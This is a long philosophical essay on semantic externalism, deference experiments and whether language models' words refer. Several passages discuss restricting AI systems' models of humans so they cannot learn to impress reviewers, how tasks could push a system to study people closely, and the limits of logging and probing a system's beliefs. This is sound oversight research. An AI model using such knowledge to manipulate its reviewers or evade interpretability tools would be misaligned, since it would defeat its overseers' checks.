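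An engineer who inspects the program might discover that it responds to mentions of swelling and stiffness regardless of the body part, so she can predict that it will go on flagging thighs. She can't discover from the program alone whether it is making mistakes, however many records she runs it on, because that depends on how the people outside use the word. She would have to check that in a source such as a dictionary.

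Unlike Burge's patient, the program does nothing that corresponds to admitting a mistake. Retraining would change its behaviour, but retraining on wrong labels would change it just as easily. Someone could therefore argue that the program has no beliefs about arthritis, and that the 40 flags are errors only by the hospital's standard. Either way, the hospital may treat 40 people for a disease they don't have. But whether the program shares the hospital's word depends partly on whether sharing a word requires something like the patient's willingness to be corrected.

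### Wikforss's objection and the sofa

Burge wrote in 1979 that incomplete understanding was "the key to the thought experiment", and that an ordinary factual mistake did not seem to be enough. Two people with the same concept can disagree about the facts, so the patient's error apparently has to be about the concept. Åsa Wikforss denies this. As Sawyer explains her argument, a claim that experts treat as part of a definition can turn out to be false, and they can abandon it and still be talking about the same thing. The patient might therefore understand "arthritis" and simply disagree with his doctor about the disease. The community that uses the word more widely might also have the same concept, but a different theory of the disease. Wikforss suggests that it could even be our own community in the future, after medical discoveries have convinced the experts that arthritis can affect ligaments.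 If so, the two patients have the same belief, and an internalist can say this without claiming that everyone has a private concept.

Sawyer replies that Wikforss has confused what the characters in the story can know with what is true in it. For all the patient and his doctor know, arthritis might occur outside the joints. But Burge stipulates that it doesn't, and he is entitled to, because it is his thought experiment. This is a good defence of the thought experiment, but it is little help to anyone using the classifier, who has no such stipulation to rely on. If researchers announced that the thigh complaint was arthritis after all, the hospital would have to decide whether it had been wrong about those 40 patients or had started to use the word differently.

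Sawyer's other reply relies on Burge's 1986 sofa example. Its main character, whom Sorgiovanni calls Tom, is an expert user of the word "sofa" who recognises sofas reliably and knows what everyone says about them. He comes to suspect that everyone is wrong, and that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. He proposes sensible tests of this theory, which on Earth would show that he is mistaken. His twin has the same bodily history but lives among objects that look like sofas and are widely known to be artworks or religious objects. Most of these objects, which philosophers call "safos", would collapse if anyone sat on them. The twin assumes that his neighbours think safos are furniture, and he starts to doubt that safos are.

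Tom is right about what his neighbours think of the objects but wrong about the objects themselves, and the reverse is true of his twin. According to Burge, their thoughts differ because Tom's are about sofas and his twin's are about safos. Neither man misunderstands a word, so Wikforss's objection does not apply.

Someone can fully understand "sofa" and still doubt that sofas are for sitting on. In Sawyer's account, Burge explains this by saying that competent speakers arrive at a definition by reflecting on standard examples. The definition that the most competent speakers agree on gives the word's meaning, but the examples can show that this definition is false. Sawyer contrasts Tom, who sorts the objects correctly but has a bad theory of them, with someone who also calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" and so has an incomplete grasp of the concept. The classifier, at least in the narrow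 community, is more like the person who mislabels armchairs.

The sofa case also makes it less clear how far social practice determines what people think. Sorgiovanni classes it as an argument for physical externalism, because the basic difference is that one planet has sofas and the other has safos. Burge himself wrote that social practices are often "not the final arbiter" of what someone thinks. Sorgiovanni looks to Wittgenstein for an argument for social externalism that doesn't rely on misunderstanding. Someone who hears "right-pointing arrow" may picture an arrow, but the picture alone doesn't determine that it points right, since a person could take it to point left. What the hearer understands must therefore depend on more than what is in his mind at that moment.

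Sawyer concedes that "broad physical externalism" may be a better name for what the sofa case supports, but she counts the objects' history and how people use them among the relevant physical differences. A system kept ignorant of people could learn that a sofa holds 300 kilograms by putting weights on it, but it could not learn that the sofa is for sitting on without learning something about the people who sit.

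### Sharing a word without deferring

Cappelen and Deutsch deny that speakers must defer to experts in order to share a word. Many philosophers have drawn that requirement from the arthritis case, but they think this misreads Burge. They point out that the word "deference" does not occur in his 1979 paper or in Putnam's essay on meaning, and that the argument works equally well without experts. Suppose someone knows a man only as Alfred, a doorman at a bar in Hoboken, and there are no experts on Alfred. If Alfred's identical twin had been given that name and taken the job instead, the speaker could have been in exactly the same inner state but thinking about the twin.

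They also doubt that anyone can say which experts matter. A rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin may know more about arthritis than anyone else, but it is hard to see how she could affect the meaning of an English word. One who speaks some English may know everything about the disease and still misapply "arthritis". Specifying experts who use the word correctly doesn't help, because the people who defer to them were supposed to get the correct use from them.

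Several of Cappelen and Deutsch's counterexamples to the claim that deference is necessary involve people who refuse to defer. Someone who won't defer to experts because he regards them as part of a machinery of repression can still be talking about arthritis when he says "arthritis". In another example, "Alfred the Anarchist" hears from a neighbour that the noise at night comes from a newborn called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and trains himself not to intend to use names as other people use them, but when he complains that Alpha screams at night, he is still talking about that baby. If deference is a matter of behaviour rather than intention, they say, Alfred can refuse to behave that way too. They add that deference wouldn't be sufficient either. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cats, Max can't make his own word "dog" mean cats just by wanting to mean whatever Bob means.

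*Individualism and Interpretation* describes a hypothetical speaker who calls stools "chairs", continues after people have told him that this is non-standard, and explains his usage to anyone unfamiliar with it. It would be perverse to say that he falsely believes stools are chairs, because he means something different by the word. This example is compatible with Alfred's, although it seems to point the other way. Alfred rejects other people's authority but still applies "Alpha" to the same baby as they do, while the man with the stools has openly adopted a different use.

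These cases make it hard to maintain that deference is strictly necessary. They are weaker evidence about a system working alone, because even the rebels talk to their neighbours and hear the words in use. Cappelen and Deutsch rely on causal connections instead, but they decline to give necessary and sufficient conditions for them and think it a mistake to expect any.

### "Whatever people here call elm"

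An internalist can accept that Burge's two patients have different beliefs and still say that those beliefs have the same narrow content. This shared content is supposed to explain why both men worry about the same pain and go to the doctor.

Chalmers, in *The Components of Content*, gives a procedure for finding narrow content. Take a complete description of a way the world might be, with a marker showing where the thinker is in it. The description may use only words that are not themselves open to Twin Earth arguments. Chalmers calls this a *scenario*. Now suppose that the scenario turns out to be the thinker's own world, and ask what he should conclude, reasoning perfectly, about what falls under his concept. The answers for all scenarios together make up a function, which Chalmers calls the concept's *epistemic intension*:

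E(s) = what the concept applies to, if scenario s is the thinker's actual world.

Chalmers says that the patient uses "arthritis" deferentially, intending at least tacitly to use it for whatever others use it for. For a *deferential concept*, E(s) is roughly whatever the word refers to in the community around the thinker in s. Let s₁ be the first patient's situation and s₂ the second's. Both men have the same function E, but E(s₁) is the set of joint inflammations and E(s₂) is the wider set of ailments. If the first man learned that he was in s₂, he should conclude that arthritis can occur in the thigh. Their beliefs differ in truth because the men are in different situations, just as two people can both think "it's raining here" and only one be right. Chalmers thinks the word's epistemic intension is arguably empty or indeterminate in a scenario where nobody uses the word.

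Burge rejects this. As Matthen explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks that any words used to specify narrow content depend on the wider environment for their own meaning. "Arthritis" shows that this can happen even with a purely descriptive term. Chalmers can reply that his scenarios need only words without this dependence, but he and Burge disagree partly about whether there are enough such words. Matthen suspects that the methods of cognitive science, not intuitions about cases, will settle the dispute.

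Even if Chalmers is right, the narrow-content response conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to leave human models out of a restricted AI system. Discussing Putnam's elms and beeches, Chalmers says that "elm", for someone who can't recognise one, picks out roughly whatever people nearby call "elm". A system that understands "elm" in this way has a very small human model, because it has to represent what people call things.

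Such a small model is probably harmless in itself. Knowing that there are speakers, and that they apply a word to some kind of tree, would not help the system impress a reviewer or tell an elm from a beech. To tell the trees apart, the system would have to find out how people use the word, by asking them, watching them or reading what they write, and each of these would teach it more about people. A system whose goal is to find "whatever people here call a treatment" therefore has an incentive to study people closely, which its designers wanted to avoid.

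A deferential concept picks out whatever the community's word refers to, but Chalmers says in *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"* that the thinker needs no belief that states this description. It is enough that good reasoning with the concept, given the facts about how the community talks, would lead to the right answer. So a system could have a deferential concept of elms without storing any sentence about people. To have the concept, though, it must be able to take in facts about how a community talks and revise its judgments to fit. A system with this ability has at least the beginnings of a model of speakers, in a form that engineers may find harder to detect than a stored sentence. Chalmers allows that his framework may not apply to a creature whose thinking is not subject to rational norms, and the sealed classifier may well be an example.

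### A link without a description

Perhaps a system could share the word with other people without representing those people. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, contrast two accounts of what it takes for two people to have the same concept. On the *matching model*, each person has an internal criterion that determines what the concept refers to, and they share the concept if their criteria match. Internalists can handle Burge's cases by including deference to other people in the criterion.

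The Schroeters argue that this makes shared concepts surprisingly rare. If Putnam's criterion for elms is whatever the tree experts say, another person shares his concept only if she would trust exactly the same people he would in every possible community. The tree experts don't share it, because they use a different criterion. Putnam's concept may even change each time he learns more about whom to trust.

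On the *binding model*, which the Schroeters favour, two uses of a word express the same concept because a causal and historical relation connects them. They compare this to belonging to the same family or biological species. A child can belong to a family without knowing who her relatives are, and a use of "elm" can belong to a tradition of talking about elms whatever the user knows about it. By default, each use inherits its reference from the tradition as a whole.

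A restricted system could then share the engineers' word without representing the engineers. The connection would be a fact about the system's history that the system wouldn't need to know. It would not add to the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, since those come mostly from what a system knows about people.

It is hard to say which connections count. A rubber stamp that prints "ELM" has a history that leads back to botanists, but it doesn't think about elms. The Schroeters also require connections within a thinker, so that what she learned about water yesterday bears on what she thinks about it today without her having to work out that the topic is the same. A machine could presumably have these without knowing anything about people. But the model also requires connections between thinkers, as in conversation, where one person's "water" thoughts are causally linked to another's.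 The Schroeters acknowledge that it remains a challenge to say exactly what the relation is. If an engineer types "elm" into a task file and leaves, it is unclear whether that counts as a conversation with the system.

The inheritance can also fail. "Madagascar" came to refer to the island because Europeans persistently misunderstood what local people used the name for, and Burge describes speakers who move to a new environment and whose words slowly change reference. The Schroeters therefore presume that speakers within a tradition share reference, unless a case like these defeats the presumption. The classifier's "arthritis" might likewise drift to the wider category, as K7 might drift to zelkovas.

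So the binding model may let a system share a word without representing people, but it doesn't help the system apply the word. If the classifier in the narrow community has inherited the word "arthritis", it cannot detect that its judgments about thighs are false. A system with the description "whatever people here call arthritis" could at least identify that it needed to find out what people there call arthritis.

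### Reading an AI system's beliefs

Externalism also makes it harder to tell what an AI system believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers work towards *thought logging*, in which a tool would list a system's most relevant goals, judgments and degrees of confidence as it runs. In the invented hospital, a log based only on the program's computations would list the same judgments in both communities, although an externalist would say the judgments differ.

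Probing, an existing technique, relies on a system's surroundings as well as its internal activity. Researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to detect from that activity whether some feature is present in the input. As Chalmers notes, they need to know the right answers to train it. For "arthritis", they would have to decide whether the 40 thigh records count as arthritis, and they would have to get that decision from a community.

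Chalmers suggests three ways of coping with externalism. The first is to supply the logging tool with facts about the environment as well as the system, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. The second is to log only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. An engineer could use it to predict which records the classifier will flag next, but not to tell whether the classifier is doing what the hospital asked. The third is to use environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions where they aren't. For example, a log could use "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", usually without losing much explanatory power.

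That description mentions a liquid and a place, but no people. For "arthritis", the description would be something like "whatever doctors around here call arthritis". This would be false in a log of the sealed classifier's judgments, because the classifier doesn't represent doctors or what they call things. An accurate entry would be clumsier, perhaps "a record of swelling, stiffness and pain, in any part of the body". Anyone who compared that entry with the hospital's medical dictionary could see whether the classifier might count a condition in the thigh as arthritis when the dictionary does not.

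## Trees, water and chairs: experiments on when speakers defer

Putnam and Burge both relied on claims about what speakers do. In Burge's example, a patient accepts his doctor's correction about what a word means. In Putnam's, a traveller from Earth stops calling the liquid in another planet's lakes "water" once he learns that it is a different substance. Neither tested whether people behave this way. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have since put similar cases to a few thousand people, and the answers depend heavily on the word and on how the question is phrased.

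### Asking an expert and accepting the answer

In 1990 the psychologist Barbara Malt described to participants things halfway between two categories, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, or a vessel between a boat and a ship. Participants chose how they would settle what to call each one. They could ask an expert, call it whichever they wanted, or say that with more time they could tell which it was. For natural kinds, 75 per cent would ask an expert, while for artefacts 63 per cent would call the thing whichever they wanted. People apparently think there is something to find out about which kind of tree it is, but that they can choose what to call the vessel.

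Braisby (2003), in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, points out that someone who asks an expert may still ignore the answer. Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, had already tested how people respond when they are given the answer. Psychology students at the Open University imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and learning from the packaging that it was genetically modified, though it still looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. In more drastic versions, half its genetic material came from something else in the same broad category (another fruit, for the apple) or from outside that category. Sixty-eight students learned only this. Another 90 also read that according to most biologists the item was, or was not, an apple (or potato, salmon or chicken), and 62 read the same about most shoppers. All the students then said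 whether they thought it was one.

Percentage of answers that the food was still an apple, potato, salmon or chicken:

| Modification | No verdict | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Genetically modified" | 96 | 88 | 24 | 86 | 64 |
| Half the genes from the same broad category | 57 | 86 | 23 | 71 | 45 |
| Half the genes from outside it | 53 | 63 | 27 | 44 | 31 |

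The biologists had a large effect. Almost everyone called a modified apple an apple until biologists denied it, and then only a quarter of the answers were yes. But about a quarter of the answers in each row went against the biologists' "no", and some students objected to letting biologists decide. One wrote that something is an apple because of how it looks and tastes to non-experts, not because it fits a biologist's definition. Another accepted biologists saying that something was a fruit, but not that it wasn't.

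Braisby repeated the experiment in 2003 with water, salt, soap and vitamin C. This time a new manufacturing process had given the product a different chemical formula. Sixty students who weren't told anyone else's verdict accepted about two of the four products as the real thing. Another 60, who were told what most chemists thought, accepted an average of 3.0 when the chemists did and 0.4 when they didn't. In a group told what most shoppers thought, the averages were 1.9 and 1.1. Half the students in the chemists' group followed the chemists every time, six stuck to their own view throughout, one consistently contradicted the chemists, and the other 23 were inconsistent. Nine of the 60 in the shoppers' group followed the shoppers every time.

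Braisby concludes that people defer to experts only to a limited extent. The influence of shoppers is, for Braisby, a further problem for Putnam, since shoppers have no special knowledge of the chemistry of soap. It is less of a problem for Burge, because what most shoppers call soap is good evidence of how the community uses the word, and on Burge's view that usage can matter even if nobody in the community is an expert.

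It is less clear what these figures imply about reference. A student who changes her answer may believe the chemists, as she would if they told her the boiling point of the liquid. Cappelen and Deutsch would call this epistemic rather than semantic deference. A student who keeps his answer may still mean what chemists mean by "salt" and think they have made a mistake.

### What people call water

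Speakers may not know Pietroski's figures for how much H₂O tea and well water contain. Someone who thought tea was only half H₂O might refuse to call it water for that reason. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask people what they think the liquids contain.

Malt's *Water is not H2O* reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. She tested *psychological essentialism*, the theory that people believe each kind has an essence, a hidden feature that makes its members what they are, and use words accordingly. The theory is about people's beliefs, so it could be true even if water has no essence. Its strong form predicts that people call a liquid "water" mainly because they think it contains H₂O. But participants thought tea was 91 per cent H₂O and salt water only 83 per cent, although salt water is a kind of water and tea presumably isn't. They also thought tears contained more H₂O than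 pond water, yet were less likely to count tears as water. Where a liquid comes from and what people do with it also seemed to affect whether they counted it as water.

The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea and coffee are water, but people don't call them that because a more informative name is available. On this view, H₂O could still determine the extension of "water", while the preference for informative names determines when people use the word. The reply works well for tea, but it makes essentialism hard to test, because every liquid people don't call water has some other name.

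In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) adapted Malt's experiments for Italian speakers and added a group of professional chemists. If laypeople rely on chemists for the extension of "water", as Putnam supposed, it matters what chemists themselves call water.

Chemists call much the same things water as everybody else. Laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent H₂O for liquids called water and 51 per cent for similar liquids with other names. Chemists' estimates averaged 96 and 68 per cent, which were closer to the true figures. In both groups, the estimates for individual liquids overlapped between the two categories. Other participants rated how typical each kind of water was and how central it was to human life. These two ratings were closely correlated among both laypeople (0.87) and chemists (0.80). Neither group's typicality ratings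 correlated reliably with estimated H₂O. Centrality alone explained 65 per cent of the variation in the chemists' typicality ratings, and adding the H₂O estimates raised this only to 67 per cent.

Chemists differed from laypeople when the question was about composition. They were as willing as laypeople to say that a given water was "a type of water", but more willing to say that it was "only partly water" or "mostly, but not entirely water". When asked which waters were similar, chemists grouped salt water, sulphurous water and swimming-pool water together, apparently because each contains a well-known chemical. Laypeople grouped salt and sulphurous water with tap water and river water. So a layperson who defers to chemists about "water" defers to people who sometimes use the word for a chemical compound and sometimes for what comes out of the tap.

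### One sense or two

Perhaps everyone uses these words in both ways. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tried some of Kripke's and Putnam's thought experiments on ordinary speakers, who often disagreed with the philosophers. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, suspected that earlier experimenters had forced people to choose between two answers when they wanted to give both.

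Six hundred people recruited online each read one story about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth whose internal makeup differed from that of water, gold or tigers. In half the stories the substance or animal looked and behaved exactly like its counterpart on Earth, and in the other half it didn't. Readers then picked one of three statements. For the liquid, the choices were that it is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water but also, if you think about what it really means to be water, a sense in which it is not.

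Among the 391 people who passed both comprehension checks, the mixed answer was the most popular for all three lookalikes, with 68 per cent for gold, 54 per cent for water and 42 per cent for tigers. Putnam's verdict, that the lookalike is simply not the real thing, got 26, 25 and 37 per cent. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Lookalikes averaged 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't", both above the midpoint.

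People can very easily agree with a statement that begins "There's a sense in which". Fifteen per cent chose the mixed answer even for a liquid that was undrinkable, didn't look like water and wasn't H₂O, and 25 per cent did so for the animal that was nothing like a tiger. That still leaves a large difference, which Tobia and colleagues explain by saying that people have two separate criteria for water. A chemist who asks for a 12-millilitre sample of water wants H₂O, while a mother who tells her child not to play in the water would mean XYZ too. Putnam could accept both examples, since he had allowed that "water" has several senses. But he thought the structural sense predominated, and these results give little support for that.

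In a later study, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Jussi Haukioja and three colleagues gave 600 people stories about new samples that were superficially identical to a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and asked about them with three different sets of questions. The answers did not fit the theory that "water" has two extensions, but were consistent with the view that underlying essence is the only criterion. However, three earlier experiments by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, reported in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), had found that both appearance and underlying nature were central to people's judgments. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more readily people accepted it. Such gradual judgments are awkward for both internalists and externalists, because on most theories of both kinds, a thing either meets the condition for being water or doesn't.

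Nationality and schooling also make a difference. Mazzuca and colleagues report that Edouard Machery and others told people in ten countries about lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges, and about a newly discovered liquid that was just like water except in its chemistry. Indian and Indonesian participants gave more weight to essence than Americans did in the lemon case, but less in the liquid case. Better-educated people favoured essence more, especially in the liquid case. This may be partly because school chemistry teaches that water *is* H₂O.

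### What the answers have to do with reference

Treating these answers as evidence for or against externalism assumes that the questions measure reference. Toorman and Haukioja tested that assumption for proper names in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*. Many experimenters had used stories modelled on Kripke's, in which most of what people believe about a famous person turns out to be false, and had asked whom the name refers to. Toorman and Haukioja's results suggest that the answers never tracked the name's reference. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends testing theories of reference against how people use a word rather than their opinions about what it refers to.

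Daniel Cohnitz and Haukioja's *Foundations for metasemantics* (2025) gives a more general account of what the evidence is for. A metasemantic theory explains why "water" refers to what it does. Cohnitz and Haukioja hold that which such theory is true of a speaker's words depends on that speaker's own psychological states and dispositions, a view they call *meta-internalism*. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, these include dispositions to apply a word in certain ways and to revise that use in response to new information.

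Suppose Ann and Ben both call a bottle of XYZ "water", and then a chemist tells them the formula. Ann says she was wrong and it never was water. Ben says he only meant something clear to drink, and keeps calling it water. Externalism gives the right account of Ann's word but not of Ben's, because only Ann lets a fact she didn't know decide what the word had applied to all along. Before they heard the formula, they might always have used "water" for exactly the same things. Researchers could easily miss the difference between them if they use a questionnaire to ask once whether XYZ is water and don't check what people take back.

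Cohnitz and Haukioja emphasise that their view is compatible with externalism about meaning. Ann's word depends on chemistry, which is outside her, even though her dispositions are her own. They contrast their view with those on which the community, or something else outside the speaker, determines which theory is true of her words. In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, they also argue that it is far from clear what sort of variation in people's use of a word would count against externalism. Two people who are equally ready to be corrected by chemistry will still call different things "water" if they have read different chemistry books.

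If they are right, engineers could learn something about the elm system's symbol K7 before sealing the system. They could slip a beech cutting labelled K7 into the rack and see how the system responds after sequencing it. If the system both removes the label and revises its earlier conclusions from that cutting, it treats K7 somewhat as Ann treats "water". If it widens K7 to cover both trees, K7 works more like Ben's word. This test needs no foresters, but it would not work for a word like "arthritis", which depends on a definition.

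### Chairs and pencils

Malt's participants were mostly willing to call an in-between vessel whatever they liked. Tasks are full of artefact terms like "boat", as when engineers ask for valves, roads, bottles and bridges. These terms seem to be the easiest case for an internalist, since the people who make and use the things already know what they are.

Putnam agreed up to a point. He thought that "chair" involves no division of linguistic labour, because nobody has to ask an expert whether something is a chair. But he denied that a definition fixes what such words apply to. His argument uses an example by Rogers Albritton in which people cut pencils open, examine them under an electron microscope, and find nerves and organs. They watch pencils spawn and the young grow up. No pencil has ever been manufactured, and the lettering on the side is perhaps camouflage. Putnam thought that people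 could coherently discover all this, and that they would report it by saying "pencils are organisms". If so, "pencils are artefacts" is not true by definition, however obvious it seems.

Putnam then applies the Twin Earth thought experiment to pencils. If pencils on Earth are manufactured, as everybody thinks, and the "pencils" on Twin Earth are organisms, a visitor from Earth would say that those are not really pencils. Putnam concludes that "pencil" is not even loosely synonymous with a description. Speakers use it for whatever has the same nature as normal local pencils, just as they use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the local water. The meaning of an artefact word can therefore depend on samples even when it doesn't depend on experts.

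Putnam is less confident about pencils than about cats, which he had once imagined turning out to be robots controlled from Mars. People believe they know roughly what makes something a pencil, so they could decide to use the word only for things that meet that condition and say, after the discovery, that there are no pencils. He calls a word with a single defining condition a *one-criterion word*. "Hunter" is nearly a pure example, because it just means one who hunts. He doubts that there are many others, since even paediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies and not doctors.

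Stephen Schwartz replied in 1978 that the story may show that "pencils are artefacts" could be false, but that it doesn't establish what Putnam needs. Suppose all pencils so far have been organisms, and a factory then starts making wooden sticks with graphite in them. Those would be pencils too. By contrast, once chemists know that water is H₂O, a factory can't make water that isn't H₂O. Schwartz concludes that form and function make something a pencil, and that pencils have no hidden nature for science to discover.

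Schwartz seems to be right on this point. A mechanical pencil has a plastic barrel, a spring and a refillable lead, and shares almost no internal structure with a wooden one, but everyone considers it a real pencil. Hilary Kornblith defended Putnam by proposing that function determines an artefact's kind, as chemical structure does for water. That preserves the claim that pencils have a common nature, but that nature is what people use them for. Putnam's pencil story still shows that people, like Burge's doubter about sofas, can discover that they were badly wrong about a familiar object without having misunderstood its name. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, even denies that natural-kind terms are a separate semantic category from words like "pencil".

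On Amie Thomasson's account of artefacts, something is a chair only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a chair. The maker's idea of what chairs are must also largely match that of earlier makers, if there were any. A rock that erosion has shaped exactly like a chair therefore isn't one. Because makers' ideas help determine what chairs are, makers as a group can't be badly wrong about them, whereas botanists as a group could be badly wrong about elms.

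Ordinary speakers pay less attention to makers than this suggests. In *Feature integration in natural language concepts*, Hampton, Storms and colleagues varied an artefact's appearance, its original intended use and its current use. Current use had the most influence on what participants called it. Thomasson could answer that people speak loosely when they call a crate with a cushion on it a chair. Either way, the word's extension depends on people, whether those who made the thing or those who use it.

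### A bridge, in metres and kilonewtons

Suppose the engineers want a restricted system to design a footbridge over a river 30 metres wide. To avoid the word "bridge", they specify a rigid structure that rests on both banks, with a flat top 3 metres wide and at least 4 metres above the water. It must carry 5 kilonewtons per square metre, roughly the load of a dense crowd. The system can compare steel with timber, simulate wind and corrosion, and prove that the structure will stand, without knowing that people exist.

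The specification doesn't have the same extension as "bridge". It excludes some bridges, since a pontoon bridge floats on the water, a rope bridge isn't rigid, and a raised drawbridge may rest on only one bank. It could also be satisfied by something that isn't a bridge, such as the flat roof of a warehouse built across the river, even if nobody could get onto it. The engineers may not mind the exclusions, because they want only one bridge. The warehouse roof matters more, since the system could give them something like it and still have done what they asked.

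Engineers could add requirements for ramps, a maximum gradient so that wheelchairs can use them, and railings high enough that people don't fall over them. Each requirement expresses a fact about human bodies as a physical specification. The system can follow it without knowing where it came from, and knowing the height of a railing doesn't help it work out how to impress a reviewer. Engineers can therefore put much of a bridge's purpose into physical terms without giving the system a model of humans, provided that they think of every requirement themselves.

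Some of the meaning of "bridge" can't be translated into a physical description of the object. Suppose a storm drops a large tree across the same river, and a week later the villagers begin to walk over it. By Thomasson's standard, the tree isn't a bridge because nobody made it, though it might become one if somebody trimmed the branches and fixed it in place for crossing. By the standard of current use, it became a bridge when the villagers started to cross. A system that had only measured the trunk, even every part of it, before and after that day couldn't tell that the word had begun to apply, because the trunk itself hadn't changed.

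A specification can omit something important about the users even when its writers know who they are. London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000, was easily strong enough for the crowds that walked across it. But as it swayed very slightly from side to side, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. It closed within days, and engineers spent much of the next two years working out how to damp the movement and installing the equipment.

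## Language models: whether words learned from text keep their reference

The engineers who specified the footbridge had to think of every requirement themselves. They could instead let a system read what people have written about bridges, including complaints about bridges that swayed. A *language model* is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and writes by making one prediction after another. While it learns, it has a record of how people use "bridge", "elm" and "treatment", but nobody talks to it or shows it a tree. Whether "elm" in its output still refers to elms depends partly on how reference passes from one user of a word to the next.

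### Kripke's chain of communication

Saul Kripke sketched the most influential account of how a name keeps its reference as it passes between speakers in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Parents name their baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from person to person in a chain. Suppose someone hears of Richard Feynman and learns only that Feynman is a famous physicist. This person couldn't explain a Feynman diagram, would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, and may forget where the name came up. The person still refers to Feynman when using the name, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

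In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch separates two parts of this account. Somebody first *fixes* the name's reference, by pointing to the person or giving a description, and other people then *transmit* it. Kripke thought that words such as "gold" work in much the same way, except that samples fix their reference, as they do for Putnam. So the reference of "elm" could also be passed along a chain to people who have never seen an elm.

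Kripke thought that a person who learns a name joins the chain only if he intends to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. In his example, someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark. He then uses it to refer to the aardvark, not the emperor. People usually meet Kripke's condition without noticing it. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether a program can meet it, and whether it has to.

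### An octopus on the line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the sceptical side its best-known example in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has nothing useful to say because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on *form*, such as marks or bytes, has no way to learn meaning.

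The example is out of date as a forecast of what language models would be able to write. The models of 2026 give sensible advice about bears, and many of them learn from images as well as text. A sceptic can still say that even perfect advice from the octopus would only be a pattern that the islander interprets.

The example also combines the question of whether the octopus could pick out a coconut with the question of whether "coconut" in its messages refers to coconuts. Koch points out that if Kripke is right, the word could refer to coconuts even if the octopus couldn't pick one out. Putnam would fail a similar test with elms and beeches.

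### Luke, the ants and Izzy

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen develop this reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. The trail doesn't say anything, although someone could read it as if it did. Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

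Luke knows of Giuseppe Peano only from that one sentence in a very short and unreliable article. If his beliefs determined what the name referred to, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. The message is false, so the name must refer to Peano. Luke has no experience of Peano, knows nothing of substance about him, and cannot tell him from Gödel. He differs from the ants because his use of the name has a history that leads back to Peano.

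Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Sceptics say the model has received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have a history too, because the people who wrote them were using "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who would get it wrong if asked.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't regard this as a proof. It works only if a language model belongs to a community of speakers in whatever way reference requires, and their evidence is that models take part in conversation in fairly normal ways. They also consider two further conditions a speaker might have to meet. The first is drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". That should be easy for a language model, because relations between words are what it learns. The second is having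 the right intention. Luke can't need the intention to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that person would be Gödel. But he may need a much lighter intention, implicitly treating himself as one of a group of speakers and using the word as they do. A small child can meet this condition without being able to say anything about reference, while ants can't meet it. They leave open whether language models can.

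Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, displays text and sends messages. He gradually learns to use it, writing things like "Get me out of here!" and eventually claiming that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano, despite his isolation.

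Izzy's case is strong evidence that a speaker doesn't need to see or touch things to refer to them. It is weaker evidence about a model that is still learning from text, because people reply to Izzy, and he wants something from them. A closer comparison would be an Izzy whose screen shows him the contents of a library but never a reply. If he typed "Peano" after years of reading, many people would probably still take him to mean Peano, but perhaps partly because he is human and they assume he is trying to say something.

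### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies that a word's history cannot in general determine its reference. He calls the view that it can *naïve externalism*, and notes that it leaves out the intention Kripke thought necessary each time a word passes from one speaker to another. Mandelkern and Linzen do not fully commit to this view, but they present it as a promising way to argue that a model's words refer.

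His argument starts from the premise that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one has to cite a difference between them. Paresis, for example, is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them do. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan don't. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and they didn't if neither of them had syphilis, but not if all three had it untreated.

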